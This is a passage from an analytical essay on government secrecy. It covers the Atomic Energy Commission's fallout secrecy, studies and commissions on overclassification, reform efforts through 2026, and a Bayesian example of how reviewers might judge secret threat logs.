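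Much of the human radiation research had appeared in medical journals, and a 1986 congressional inquiry had covered some of it but attracted little notice. Most Americans were still astonished when newspapers reported the experiments in late 1993. Pozen's example of a deep secret therefore consisted partly of facts that anyone could have found but few people had put together. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), opens with the advisory committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public.

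### The dispute over fallout

In 1953 the Commission and RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, began to study how much radioactive material from weapons tests had entered human bodies around the world. They called the study Project Sunshine. It concentrated on strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission that lodges in bone, so the researchers needed human bones. RAND proposed taking twelve tissue samples from each of six places, including Boston, England and Japan. Officials used a cover story to conceal the study's purpose while they collected material, including the bones of stillborn infants.

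The Commission had a real security reason to withhold some of the results. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)* that readers could make little sense of the fallout data without knowing how much of each explosion's energy came from fission. But that figure was a strong clue to the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, 77 percent of the energy came from fission in a layer of ordinary uranium.

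In December 1954 the physicist Hans Bethe, whose magazine article the Commission had censored in 1950, told Libby that the Commission could publish the fission figures but leave out the total size of the explosions, so that nobody could calculate the proportion that came from fission. As a test, Bethe had also asked Philip Morrison, who had worked on the wartime bomb but had no access to hydrogen bomb secrets, to work out the weapon from press reports about Castle Bravo, the 1954 Pacific test that contaminated fish far from the site. Morrison estimated that fission had contributed at most 0.6 megatons, but it had actually contributed 10 of the 15 megatons.

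Bethe concluded that the data were safe to release. Wellerstein finds it odd to rely so heavily on one man's failure. Another physicist, Ralph Lapp, soon reached roughly the right answer without official help, and a version of Lapp's idea appeared in *Life* magazine in December 1955. The Commission released an edited version of the Sunshine report in 1956. By then, the Soviet Union had already learned how to make a hydrogen bomb.

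The advisory committee had more trouble finding a security reason for hiding the collection of human tissue, and surviving participants could not easily supply one in 1995. A February 1955 letter shows how officials combined security concerns with worries about public reaction. Libby wrote to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific. He explained that the survey itself did not involve Restricted Data, though its results would, because they could reveal information about weapons. The Commission had nevertheless classified the survey as Secret because it wanted to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish and worried that unfriendly governments might use news of bomb debris near Formosa, now Taiwan, to embarrass the United States.

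Outsiders could check the Commission's claims about fallout without a security clearance because fallout landed where they lived. A researcher at Eastman Kodak noticed that a batch of film had fogged, traced the film's materials to Iowa and deduced that the wind had carried radiation there from an explosion. After Bravo, investigators mapped where fishing boats had caught radioactive fish. In 1957 Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health, suggested measuring strontium-90 in children's milk teeth, and Libby replied that it was a good idea. A citizens' group in St. Louis began collecting teeth the next year. In 1961 it reported in *Science* that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s.

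Ranchers near the Nevada test site were in a weaker position because their case depended on evidence the Commission held. When sheep died after tests in 1953, the Commission concluded that radiation was not responsible and paid no compensation. The ranchers sued and lost. After hearings in 1979, a House subcommittee concluded that the Commission had suppressed evidence during the trial. The original judge later agreed and called the suppression fraudulent, but an appeals court overturned his ruling. It therefore remains uncertain whether secrecy defeated a valid claim, but the case shows that such a suspicion can last for decades.

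Withholding the Sunshine data may not have helped the Commission. Bethe favoured publication because he thought the truth would calm people. When Columbia University researchers published their strontium-90 measurements in February 1957, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Study Discounts Risk In Nuclear Fall-Out". Libby came to think that openness had made foreign governments friendlier to American tests. But his colleagues tried to control the timing of bad news. In March 1958 the Commission's head of information, Morse Salisbury, sought agreement to delay a book on the medical condition of Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout. According to Salisbury (1958), in *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese*, an admiral on the staff wanted to hold the book until about August 1, after being asked whether publishing it during the coming tests would damage world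 opinion. The delay would have kept the evidence from readers until it was too late to affect the tests.

The dispute faded after 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Participants disagreed about what the Commission's research had contributed. J. Laurence Kulp, who led the work at Columbia, said in 1995 that Sunshine had supplied the scientific basis for the treaty. William Neuman, who had spoken for a panel of Commission-linked experts at congressional hearings in 1959, wrote to the Commission's chairman in 1973 that the Eisenhower administration had expected its biologists to persuade the public to accept fallout. He said this had nearly torn their division apart and that the treaty had rescued them. Neuman's account is more credible because he was criticising his own side, but he wrote it more than a decade after the events.

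### The overseers who had full access

In 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, to supervise the Commission. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee's members could see secret information that other members of Congress could not.

The Joint Committee became the Commission's ally on the point that mattered most for safety, because it wanted more reactors built sooner. Overseers who complain that an agency is too timid in promoting a technology are poorly placed to complain that it is too lenient in regulating it. Walker and Wellock describe a bitter personal feud in the 1950s between Anderson and the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, but the main policy quarrel was over speed. Strauss wanted private companies to build the plants, and the Democratic majority on the Joint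 Committee thought this too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill that would have ordered the Commission to build six pilot plants, each of a different design. The bill failed narrowly, and the Commission came under heavy pressure to produce results.

Members of the Joint Committee sometimes complained that the Commission was too lenient. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the Commission granted a construction permit, which set off an angry dispute with the Joint Committee. The next year Congress required the panel to make its reports on reactor applications public, so later critics could use them without a security clearance. The Joint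 Committee also held public hearings on fallout in 1957 and 1959.

It is hard to say how much of the alliance was due to secrecy. Congressional committees often grow attached to the programmes they oversee, including those that involve no secrets. Secrecy probably made the attachment harder to challenge, because legislators outside the Joint Committee had little independent information. Libby's letter about the Pacific survey also shows that even full access was of limited use. Anderson was not on good terms with the Commission's leadership, and Libby told him candidly that the survey was classified partly to avoid embarrassment. But Anderson could not explain this to the public without revealing the survey's purpose, which was secret.

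### Why Congress abolished the Commission

The criticism that brought down the Commission mostly concerned civilian reactors. From 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Commission's own Livermore laboratory, argued in books, articles and testimony that the small amounts of radioactivity reactors release in normal operation would cause cancer and genetic damage. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts that the Commission retreated in 1971 and proposed stricter limits. Environmentalists also objected to the heat that power plants discharge into rivers and lakes, which was a bigger problem for nuclear plants because they needed about 50 percent more cooling water than coal or oil plants of the same capacity. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission was not properly applying the new law on environmental review.

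The most damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. If the system fails, the core can melt. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts about whether the water would reach the core. The Commission held six months of public hearings on the question between January 1972 and July 1973. Critics questioned the Commission's own specialists at the hearings, some of whom admitted they shared the doubts. The Commission announced new cooling requirements in December 1973.

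The case against the Commission as a regulator rested largely on evidence that was public or that critics could force into public view. Some of it began as internal opinion that the Commission was reluctant to publicize. But reactor safety data were generally unclassified, companies had to file safety analyses to obtain licences, and opponents could take part in licensing hearings. The government had opened civilian nuclear technology in 1954 to help industry, but the greater access also helped industry's critics.

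Safety was only part of the reason for the abolition, however. The bill's supporters wanted stronger regulation, but they also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency at a time of energy shortages. The Commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, backed the plan for a new research agency. The bill's sponsor, Holifield, had pushed for more reactors in 1956 and still sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that August, according to a membership list the committee printed (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). One congressman described the Commission as "falling apart", a phrase that a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2014) uses in his account of the breakup. Several of the agency's friends voted to break it up, so the abolition was not simply a victory of outside reviewers over a secretive agency. But public distrust explains why they put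 regulation in a separate body.

President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, the national laboratories and the weapons programme, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The weapons work therefore moved to a new agency twice in three years, but it continued under the same Restricted Data laws. The Department of Energy (2025) reports that more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including managing the stockpile and cleaning up old sites.

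The most embarrassing secrets played no part in Congress's decision to abolish the Commission in 1974. A public accounting of the plutonium injections came about two decades later. As late as 1993, official auditors had counted only thirteen occasions on which the government had secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment. The Defense and Energy Departments found many more when they searched their records again.

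The Commission's history shows that secrecy does not make an agency safe from abolition. It is weaker evidence that secrecy saved the weapons programme, even though reviewers broke up the open half of the agency and left the secret half alone. The programme also had political support because of the Cold War and faced no licensing hearings where its neighbours could object, so it might well have survived full disclosure. This case also doesn't show whether the Commission was worse than other secretive agencies. Investigators found Haywood's memorandum because a later administration opened the files, and few agencies that enforce prohibitions have had their files searched so thoroughly.

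## Overclassification and what the commissions found

The committee reviewing the imagined chemical inspectorate couldn't count on a search like the one that exposed the Atomic Energy Commission. If the inspectorate's managers said their evidence was properly secret, the committee would want to know how often officials are right about this. American commissions, auditors and legislators have studied that question since the 1950s, and nearly all have concluded that the government classifies too much.

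### Unnecessary, too high, too long

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the legal test for secrecy, or classifying information too highly or for too long. The inspectorate would classify unnecessarily if it marked its office rent Secret. It would classify too highly if it marked next month's inspection schedule Top Secret, because a leak would spoil some inspections but do no exceptionally grave damage. It would classify for too long if it still kept that schedule secret ten years later, when the old visits no longer revealed anything about current methods.

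Classifying documents unnecessarily or for too long keeps evidence from the public. Classifying a document at a higher level than necessary mostly affects people with clearances, because fewer of them are allowed to read it.

The legal test for classification is fairly easy to meet, since an official only has to reasonably expect that disclosure would cause some damage and be able to describe it. Information can pass that test even if publishing it would do more good than keeping it secret. Some people who complain of overclassification seem to count such information as overclassified, which may be one reason their estimates are so high.

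### How much is overclassified

The best-known estimate of overclassification comes from Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission. In July 2004, after reading the intelligence on al-Qaeda, he told a reporter, "Three quarters of what I read that was classified should not have been." Unredacted gives the quotation and its source. A month later Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classified information was overclassified. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, thought only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

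These people had read a lot of secret material, and Haave in particular had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since her office helped run the system. But they gave impressions rather than counts, and they did not separate the three kinds of overclassification. Senator John Kerry was a little more specific in 1993, after a Senate committee had reviewed thousands of classified documents about Americans missing from the Vietnam War. In the *Chairman's Foreword* to his commission's 1997 report, Moynihan quotes Kerry as saying that no more than a couple of hundred pages had any "current classification importance". Much of that material was about twenty years old, so Kerry's remark is mainly evidence that documents were kept secret for too long.

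Auditors who checked documents against the rules have reported lower figures. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined 1,353 of the more than 25,000 records that agencies had removed from the National Archives' open shelves for classification reasons. It found that 64 percent clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, questioned the classification of 29 of the 111 documents it examined from the office of the Secretary of Defense.

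These audits suggest that a quarter to a third of the documents were secret without a clear justification. Neither sample represents the whole government, because ISOO looked at deliberately withdrawn records and the Accountability Office did not choose its documents at random.

For ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources. Others included the wrong duration of classification and mistakes in naming who had classified the document. The 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification, because a document with a faulty label may still deserve to be secret.

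Congress sought better evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to evaluate classification at least twice by September 2016. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general reported some overclassification but did not believe it had concealed lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassing facts. The Justice Department's inspector general found several documents that wrongly marked unclassified information as secret, but no sign of widespread misclassification. These reviewers had full access and are harder to dismiss than Kean, but they worked inside the departments they were judging.

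Employees with clearances can also formally challenge a classification. According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, published in May 2018, they brought 721 challenges in fiscal 2017. The original decision stood in 88 percent and was overturned at least partly in 8 percent. Challenges were too rare for these results to be reassuring. Officials made about 49 million classification decisions that year. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, and the six main intelligence agencies together accounted for three.

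### Whether the estimates are fair

Officials can fairly call Kean's figure an anecdote, but the 2006 audits used defined samples and also found a substantial problem. No published audit seems to have drawn a random sample from the whole government, and outsiders cannot draw one because the agencies hold the documents. The lack of good statistics is therefore a weak argument for trusting the agencies.

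Another objection is that hindsight misleads. A report on al-Qaeda that looked harmless in 2004 might, if released in 2000, have warned its members that somebody was listening to them, and the legal test is what an official could reasonably expect at the time. This is a serious problem for Kean's estimate, because he read the documents after the attacks, but much less of one for claims that documents stay secret too long. Officials should release a document once it becomes harmless, even if they were right to classify it.

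The third objection is that harmless facts can become harmful in combination. Suppose the chemical inspectorate publishes its inspections by county one year and by month the next. Neither table reveals much, but together they might show that nobody inspects the northern counties in winter. An auditor who reviews one document at a time would miss this and, if officials had classified the second table, might wrongly call it overclassified. The rule that lets officials classify compilations exists for cases like this.

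Almost any fact could be part of some harmful combination, so a reviewer can reasonably ask the agency to name the other facts and explain what they would reveal together. The agency could also give the unclassified pieces to an analyst who doesn't know the secret and see what they work out. Hans Bethe did this with Philip Morrison and the fallout data in 1954, though Ralph Lapp's later success shows that several analysts would have been a better test than one.

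### What the government has stopped counting

For years ISOO published the number of classification decisions. Agencies reported 258,633 original decisions, or new secrets, in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, figures that FAS (2016) describes as estimates. The count fell to 39,240 in 2016, the lowest since record-keeping began in 1980 (Aftergood, 2017, *Number of New Secrets in 2016 At New Low*). It rose 49 percent to 58,501 in 2017.

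FAS (2017) reasoned that the long decline probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy under President Obama if errors in the data had stayed roughly constant. That is plausible, but the State Department's inspector general had already cast doubt on that department's figures. A trivial technical detail also counts the same as a major policy secret. Derivative decisions, in which people copy or summarise existing secrets, numbered over 49 million in 2017, but agencies estimated that total and ISOO could not easily verify it.

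ISOO estimated that the government spent $16.89 billion on classification in 2016 and $18.39 billion in 2017, and that contractors spent another $1.49 billion in 2017. Much of the money pays for background checks, guards and secure computers, many of which the government would need even if it classified only what the law allows. The totals are therefore not the cost of overclassification, though they are sometimes quoted that way.

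The 2017 figures are the last government-wide counts. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, explained in the opening letter of its *2018 Report to the President*, dated August 2019, that he had dropped the statistical format because the office needed more uniform and accurate ways to collect information. His successors have not solved the problem. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, roughly $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

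ISOO still counts the officials who may create new secrets. There were 1,661 in fiscal 2024, down from 1,867 in 2017. At one agency, four of these officials had not made a classification decision in nearly fifteen years. Nobody outside the government can now tell whether officials classify more or less than they did in 2017, and apparently nobody inside can tell with confidence either.

### Why officials classify too much

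An analyst at the inspectorate could lose her clearance and her job for failing to mark a secret paragraph about laboratory tests. If she wrongly marks a paragraph Secret, probably nobody will notice, because the people who would have wanted to read it never see it. A House subcommittee identified this imbalance in June 1958. It blamed overclassification at the Defense Department largely on a lack of punishment for classifying too much, according to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the Moynihan Commission's report.

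On paper, the president's order now allows agencies to punish both mistakes. It also requires them to evaluate staff who work with a lot of classified information on how well they handle it. ISOO reported in 2019, almost ten years after Obama signed the order, that many agencies had not yet added this to their evaluations.

Copying multiplies the effect of each original decision. In 2017 officials made roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one. The people who make these derivative decisions are supposed to consult classification guides, but ISOO found fault with eight of the nine guides it examined in fiscal 2024. Three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency had a compliant guide, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. These findings suggest that people still classify "more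 by rote than by reason", as the Moynihan Commission complained.

Competition between agencies also encourages secrecy. In a 1960 survey of a thousand Cubans, the social scientist Lloyd Free found that most respondents strongly supported Fidel Castro and were unlikely to turn against him. American agencies received the results, but in April 1961 the United States still backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to set off an uprising. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if it had been classified. Nobody can test that guess, but if he was right, writers who want officials to notice their reports have a reason to classify them.

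Agencies also guard their control over information. In 1947, Congress told the head of American intelligence to protect "sources and methods" without defining either term. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies had stretched this protection to cover books, newspapers and broadcasts, on the theory that an adversary might infer how analysts used them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), by Lauren Harper, describes the CIA overruling the State Department's decisions to release documents.

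It is harder to know how often officials classify information to avoid embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Kerry thought that secrecy in the files he saw more often than not hid "negative political information", but the Defense Department's inspector general found no such motive. When the army classified parts of a 2004 report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, ISOO's director, J. William Leonard, objected but called the decision a "bureaucratic impulse", which suggests habit more than a cover-up. Embarrassment may well explain only a small share of classified documents, but the motive would be strongest for those that show an agency failing, which are the ones a sunset review needs.

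Max Weber, the German sociologist, had a more general explanation. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he described the official secret as an invention of bureaucracy. Officials have power over politicians because they know more, so they conceal their knowledge and intentions even where secrecy lacks the practical use it has in diplomacy and war. Weber expected officials to resist a parliament that tried to get facts from its own experts, because an ill-informed parliament is weak.

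Much overclassification comes from analysts who are unsure whether to classify something and do so to protect their jobs. If fear of punishment is the main cause, fairer penalties should help. If Weber is right that bureaucracies keep secrets to increase their power, agency heads will have little interest in enforcing those penalties, and someone outside the agency needs the authority to make them disclose information. The evidence fits both explanations, and both are probably true.

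### The inquiries from 1956 to 1985

The first of these inquiries to report was a committee that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson appointed in 1956 under Charles Coolidge, a lawyer and former assistant secretary. According to Free Government Information's *1956 Report on Classified Information (Coolidge Committee)*, the committee dealt with both overclassification and leaks. It concluded that overclassification had become serious, partly because standards were vague and nobody punished it. It wanted the Secretary to lead efforts to reduce overclassification and fewer officials to have authority to mark documents Top Secret. Two years later, the House subcommittee still found much the same problem in the department. The subcommittee recommended independent review of complaints, a date on each document for review or release, and discipline for people who overclassified. Later presidents adopted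 versions of the first two.

The Wright Commission, which Congress created in 1955 under the lawyer Loyd Wright, took the Communist threat very seriously, but it warned in 1957 that overclassification slowed scientific progress and so made the country lose its lead over its rivals. It proposed abolishing the Confidential level, which still exists. But it also proposed making it a crime for people outside the government, including journalists, to disclose information they knew was classified. Moynihan, who admired the commission's care, wrote that nobody seriously considered its proposals.

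According to the Moynihan Commission, the Defense Department's Task Force on Secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, concluded in 1970 that the system needed "major surgery" because of its cost and the uncertainty it created about public policy, whereas some early inquiries had thought small adjustments would be enough. The task force thought the government could profitably cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and that most of the rest needed protection for only one to five years. Its members included Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist and a firm supporter of nuclear weapons, so the report is hard to attribute to hostility towards the military.

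President Nixon's 1972 order introduced automatic release after six, eight or ten years, depending on the classification level, with exemptions. It's unclear how much the task force influenced this. The order also set up the interagency committee that later became ISOO.

In 1985, after the FBI arrested John Walker, who had sold naval codes to the Soviet Union, the Defense Department asked a retired general, Richard Stilwell, to lead a review of its security. The Stilwell Commission mainly wanted stronger protection, but it also reported that the department classified too much information, often at too high a level. It found that people who signed classified documents often gave the markings little thought, and wanted to hold them responsible. Twelve years later, Moynihan's commission found that accountability for secrecy across the government "barely exists".

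### Moynihan's case for regulating secrecy

Congress created the Moynihan Commission in 1994, only the second statutory inquiry into government secrecy. Moynihan's main idea was that secrecy is a form of regulation. The government has to publish ordinary regulations because they control how people behave, and it began doing so systematically in 1935, in the *Federal Register*. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let citizens challenge regulations in court, and the Freedom of Information Act followed twenty years later. Classification controls what citizens may know, but they can't object to most classification decisions because they can't see the individual decisions.

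The analogy is imperfect because classification mainly binds people with clearances and leaves most others free to publish what they find out. But it does explain why secrecy tends to grow. Unlike firms facing a costly safety rule, few people complain about a classified report, because they don't know it exists. Following the analogy, the commission also called declassification a form of deregulation, a term that may have been well chosen to appeal to the Congress of 1997.

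The commission argued that excessive secrecy damages policy because officials make decisions without information that other officials have. Moynihan thought the Soviet Union had declined partly because its leaders rarely knew what was going on. His American example was the Bay of Pigs, though in that case the useful information was public and officials disregarded it.

The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* of the commission's 1997 report states that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. Officials also routinely leaked secrets to win arguments with one another. This gave the least scrupulous an advantage, since an official who obeyed the rules could not answer a misleading leak.

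The commission argued that free exchange among scientists leads to discoveries and economic growth, while secrecy keeps researchers from learning of one another's work. The Wright Commission had made a similar argument forty years earlier. The argument is reasonable, but neither commission measured the loss, and it would be very hard to count discoveries that nobody made.

Secrecy also wastes effort protecting the wrong things. An estimated two million federal officials and a million people in industry could classify information, and in 1995 they made about 3.6 million classification decisions, almost 400,000 of them at Top Secret. The commission thought people would respect the system more, and protect important secrets better, if there were fewer secrets.

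The commission's main proposal was that Congress set the principles of classification by statute and leave the details to the president. Apart from nuclear information, classification rested almost entirely on presidential orders, which each president could rewrite.

| Proposal in 1997 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A statute allowing classification only where there is a "demonstrable need" | Congress has not passed one |
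| Officials must weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying | The president's order does not require this when officials first classify information |
| No classification where there is significant doubt | The order has this rule, but nobody can sue under it |
| Ten years of secrecy, unless the agency recertifies the need using a current risk assessment | Ten years is the default, but officials can choose up to twenty-five at the start |
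| Release after thirty years, unless it would demonstrably harm a person or current government activities | The order provides for automatic release at twenty-five years, with broader exemptions |
| The statute gives no authority to withhold information from Congress | No such statute exists |
| A national declassification centre | Obama created one in 2009, but the originating agencies still decide what to release |
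| An independent office that can demand compliance | ISOO issues binding directives but takes guidance from the president's national security adviser |

Presidents therefore adopted several of the commission's ideas while Congress left its central proposal alone. Harper describes that recommendation as "largely ignored".

The history of earlier time limits shows why the commission wanted them in a statute. Nixon's schedule stayed in force for six years. In 1978 President Carter set a general limit of six years for new secrets, with longer periods for exceptional cases. President Reagan dropped the fixed limits in 1982 and let officials classify information for as long as national security required. Reagan would have needed Congress to do this if the limits had been in a statute. President Clinton set a ten-year limit in 1995.

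The commission's proposed ten-year limit would also require an agency to justify keeping a document secret again after ten years, on the evidence available then. At present an official can set a date twenty-five years away on the day the document is written, when the reasons for secrecy look strongest. If the imagined chemical ban lasted ten years, its earliest threat assessments would come up for review just as the legislature was voting on renewal, but the latest and most relevant ones would not yet be due. A time limit is therefore more useful for checking whether the original case for a ban was sound than for deciding whether the danger persists.

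Time limits also fail if agencies cannot review old records quickly enough. In 1997 the government held over 1.5 billion pages that were more than twenty-five years old and still classified. Twenty years later, agencies released only 55 percent of the pages they examined under the automatic declassification rules. Many used a pass-fail method, withholding a whole record because part of it was still sensitive. The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals decided 37 in fiscal 2018 and finished the year with a backlog of 1,217, which would take about 33 years to clear at that pace.

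### After September 11

The 9/11 Commission criticized agencies for failing to share what they knew about the attackers. In its 2004 report, it concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification. Officials risked punishment for sharing information and gained little from it, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. The commission recommended publishing the total intelligence budget and creating better incentives to share information.

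Congress ordered publication of the budget total in 2007. It also cited the commission when it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, so this inquiry had more legislative success than most. The argument probably appealed to security officials because it treated overclassification as a danger to security. But sharing secrets among agencies does little for outsiders, since a document shared with more departments may still be withheld from the public.

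Congress had already created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. In 2012 the Board proposed reducing the three levels of classification to two and protecting officials who decided in good faith to classify information at a lower level or leave it unclassified. The second proposal directly addressed the lopsided penalties. The three levels remain, and the president's order still has no such protection.

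The Public Interest Declassification Board can only recommend that records be released, even when a case looks simple. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends releasing seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports on al-Qaeda, all produced for the 9/11 Commission. The commission had wanted these records to become public, but they were still classified in May 2026.

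### Why the same finding recurs

Moynihan's commission knew that many inquiries had come before it "with little impact". Most could only advise the officials whose behaviour they criticised. Those officials accepted new training, offices and review dates fairly readily, but were slower to accept penalties for overclassification or outsiders with the power to release documents. An official who releases a document takes all the blame if something goes wrong, while the public gains a little from each release.

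A more sympathetic explanation starts from the argument, made by defenders of the Restricted Data rule, that mistaken secrecy is easier to correct than a disclosure. If that is right, a sensible system would err towards secrecy, and every inquiry would find some overclassification. This probably accounts for part of the finding. But the argument assumes that agencies correct their mistakes quickly, and the backlogs show that they do not, which weakens the defence.

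Reform is possible, though. If the counts are even roughly right, agencies created far fewer new secrets in 2016 than in 2005. During a 2017 review, they cancelled 221 classification guides and merged 533 others. These gains came from sustained White House attention, which a later president may not provide.

### Reform efforts up to late 2026

Recent attempts to reform classification have followed the usual pattern. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) describes plans by Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Republican, for a declassification bill. In June 2022 the National Security Council told agencies to begin overhauling the classification rules, but by the end of 2024 the talks had produced no new policy. A bipartisan 2024 bill, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, would have started work on a clearer definition of "damage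 to the national security".

Harper proposed in September 2026 that Congress build on that bill. She would fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and reward employees who successfully challenge a classification, which would make the penalties less lopsided. She would also require agencies to audit their classification decisions, publish what secrecy costs them and spend 10 percent of that amount on declassification. This "tax" would give agency heads a financial reason to classify less, but only if they reported their costs honestly, and the recent figures on security clearances give some reason to doubt that they would.

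The Pentagon is trying software to help classify information. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) reports that on October 5 the deputy secretary ordered a limited version of an AI-assisted classification system within 180 days. An earlier Air Force notice had attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated tools, and cited a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The rollout was under way by November 24, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Software could apply a classification guide more consistently than tired analysts do and help with the backlog. If the guide is too broad, however, software will not help much and could overclassify documents faster.

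The Pentagon has asked Congress for more power to withhold information that is not classified. The Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* (2026) describes a proposal that would exempt certain sensitive but unclassified information from federal and state public records laws. The Secretary of Defense would have to find in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. If Congress agrees, outsiders might not see much more even if the number of classified documents falls sharply.

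President Trump has also treated declassification as a matter of personal discretion. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the president's remarks about Bill Pulte, one of his officials, alarmed people who feared that intelligence secrets would be exposed. A former official warned that careless releases could ruin cyber operations, harm relations with other countries or get people killed. Discretionary releases might also give outsiders important records, as Hazel O'Leary's did in the 1990s. But an official who can release whatever he likes can also release only the documents that support his side, and reviewers would have no way of knowing what he had left out.

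## Secret threat assessments

A threat assessment is an official judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is, and it is easy to release selectively. The committee reviewing the chemical ban could see that nobody had used the chemical in an attack for ten years. The inspectorate would credit the ban, while the firms that wanted to make the chemical would answer that nobody was trying to misuse it any more. Both explanations are consistent with ten years without an attack, so the committee would need evidence that the inspectorate keeps secret to tell which is right.

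### What ten quiet years show

Under Bayes' rule, the committee multiplies its earlier odds by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under the two explanations. In an invented example, the committee starts at even odds that the threat is live. A year without an attack has probability 0.99 if the threat is live and well policed, and probability 1 if there is no threat. Ten quiet years multiply the odds by $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, so the probability of a live threat falls from 50 percent to 47.5 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would take about 219 quiet years.

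The committee could still learn something from the quiet record. If the threat were active and badly policed, so that each year had only a 70 percent chance of being quiet, the chance of ten quiet years in a row would be less than 3 percent. The committee could therefore mostly rule out a frequent danger that inspectors were failing to stop. But it could not tell whether the ban worked, whether nobody needed it, or whether enforcement was useless and the danger was rare anyway.

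Suppose the inspectorate keeps a secret log of attempts to make or buy the chemical. The number of entries in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If the threat is live, the log averages 3 entries a year. If it isn't, false alarms produce an average of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. These numbers are invented too. A year with $k$ entries multiplies the odds that the threat is live by $15^k e^{-2.8}$.

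| Entries in one year | Probability if the threat is live | Probability if there is no threat | Updated probability of a live threat, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 81.9% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

A year with no entries therefore changes the committee's view more than two centuries without an attack would. One entry leaves its view roughly unchanged, and a second makes the committee nearly certain.

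But the committee can use these figures only if it knows how entries get into the log, and the inspectorate decides what counts as an attempt. Suppose that a year before the vote, managers tell staff to start logging vague online enquiries about the chemical. This adds an average of 2.8 entries a year whether or not the threat is live, so the mean becomes 5.8 with a live threat and 3 without one. If the log for that year shows three entries and the committee assumes the old definition, it will be 99.5 percent sure that the threat is live. If it knows about the change, it will put the probability at 31 percent, because three entries are now about what it should expect without a threat.

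Nobody in this example has falsified anything. The managers may have had a good reason for the change, since it is sensible to write down more after a scare.

An empty log can mislead in the other direction. If 2.8 of the 3 yearly entries under a live threat were real attempts, and inspectors began to catch only a tenth of those, the probability of a live threat after a year with no entries would be 43 percent instead of 6 percent. The committee therefore needs to know how an attempt is defined and when that definition changed, and it needs some independent check on detection. Anyone reviewing a secret log of attempts to train a banned AI model would need the same. The inspectorate could probably publish much of the definition's history without publishing the log, though a very precise definition might show buyers how to avoid notice.

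### Why silence is hard to interpret

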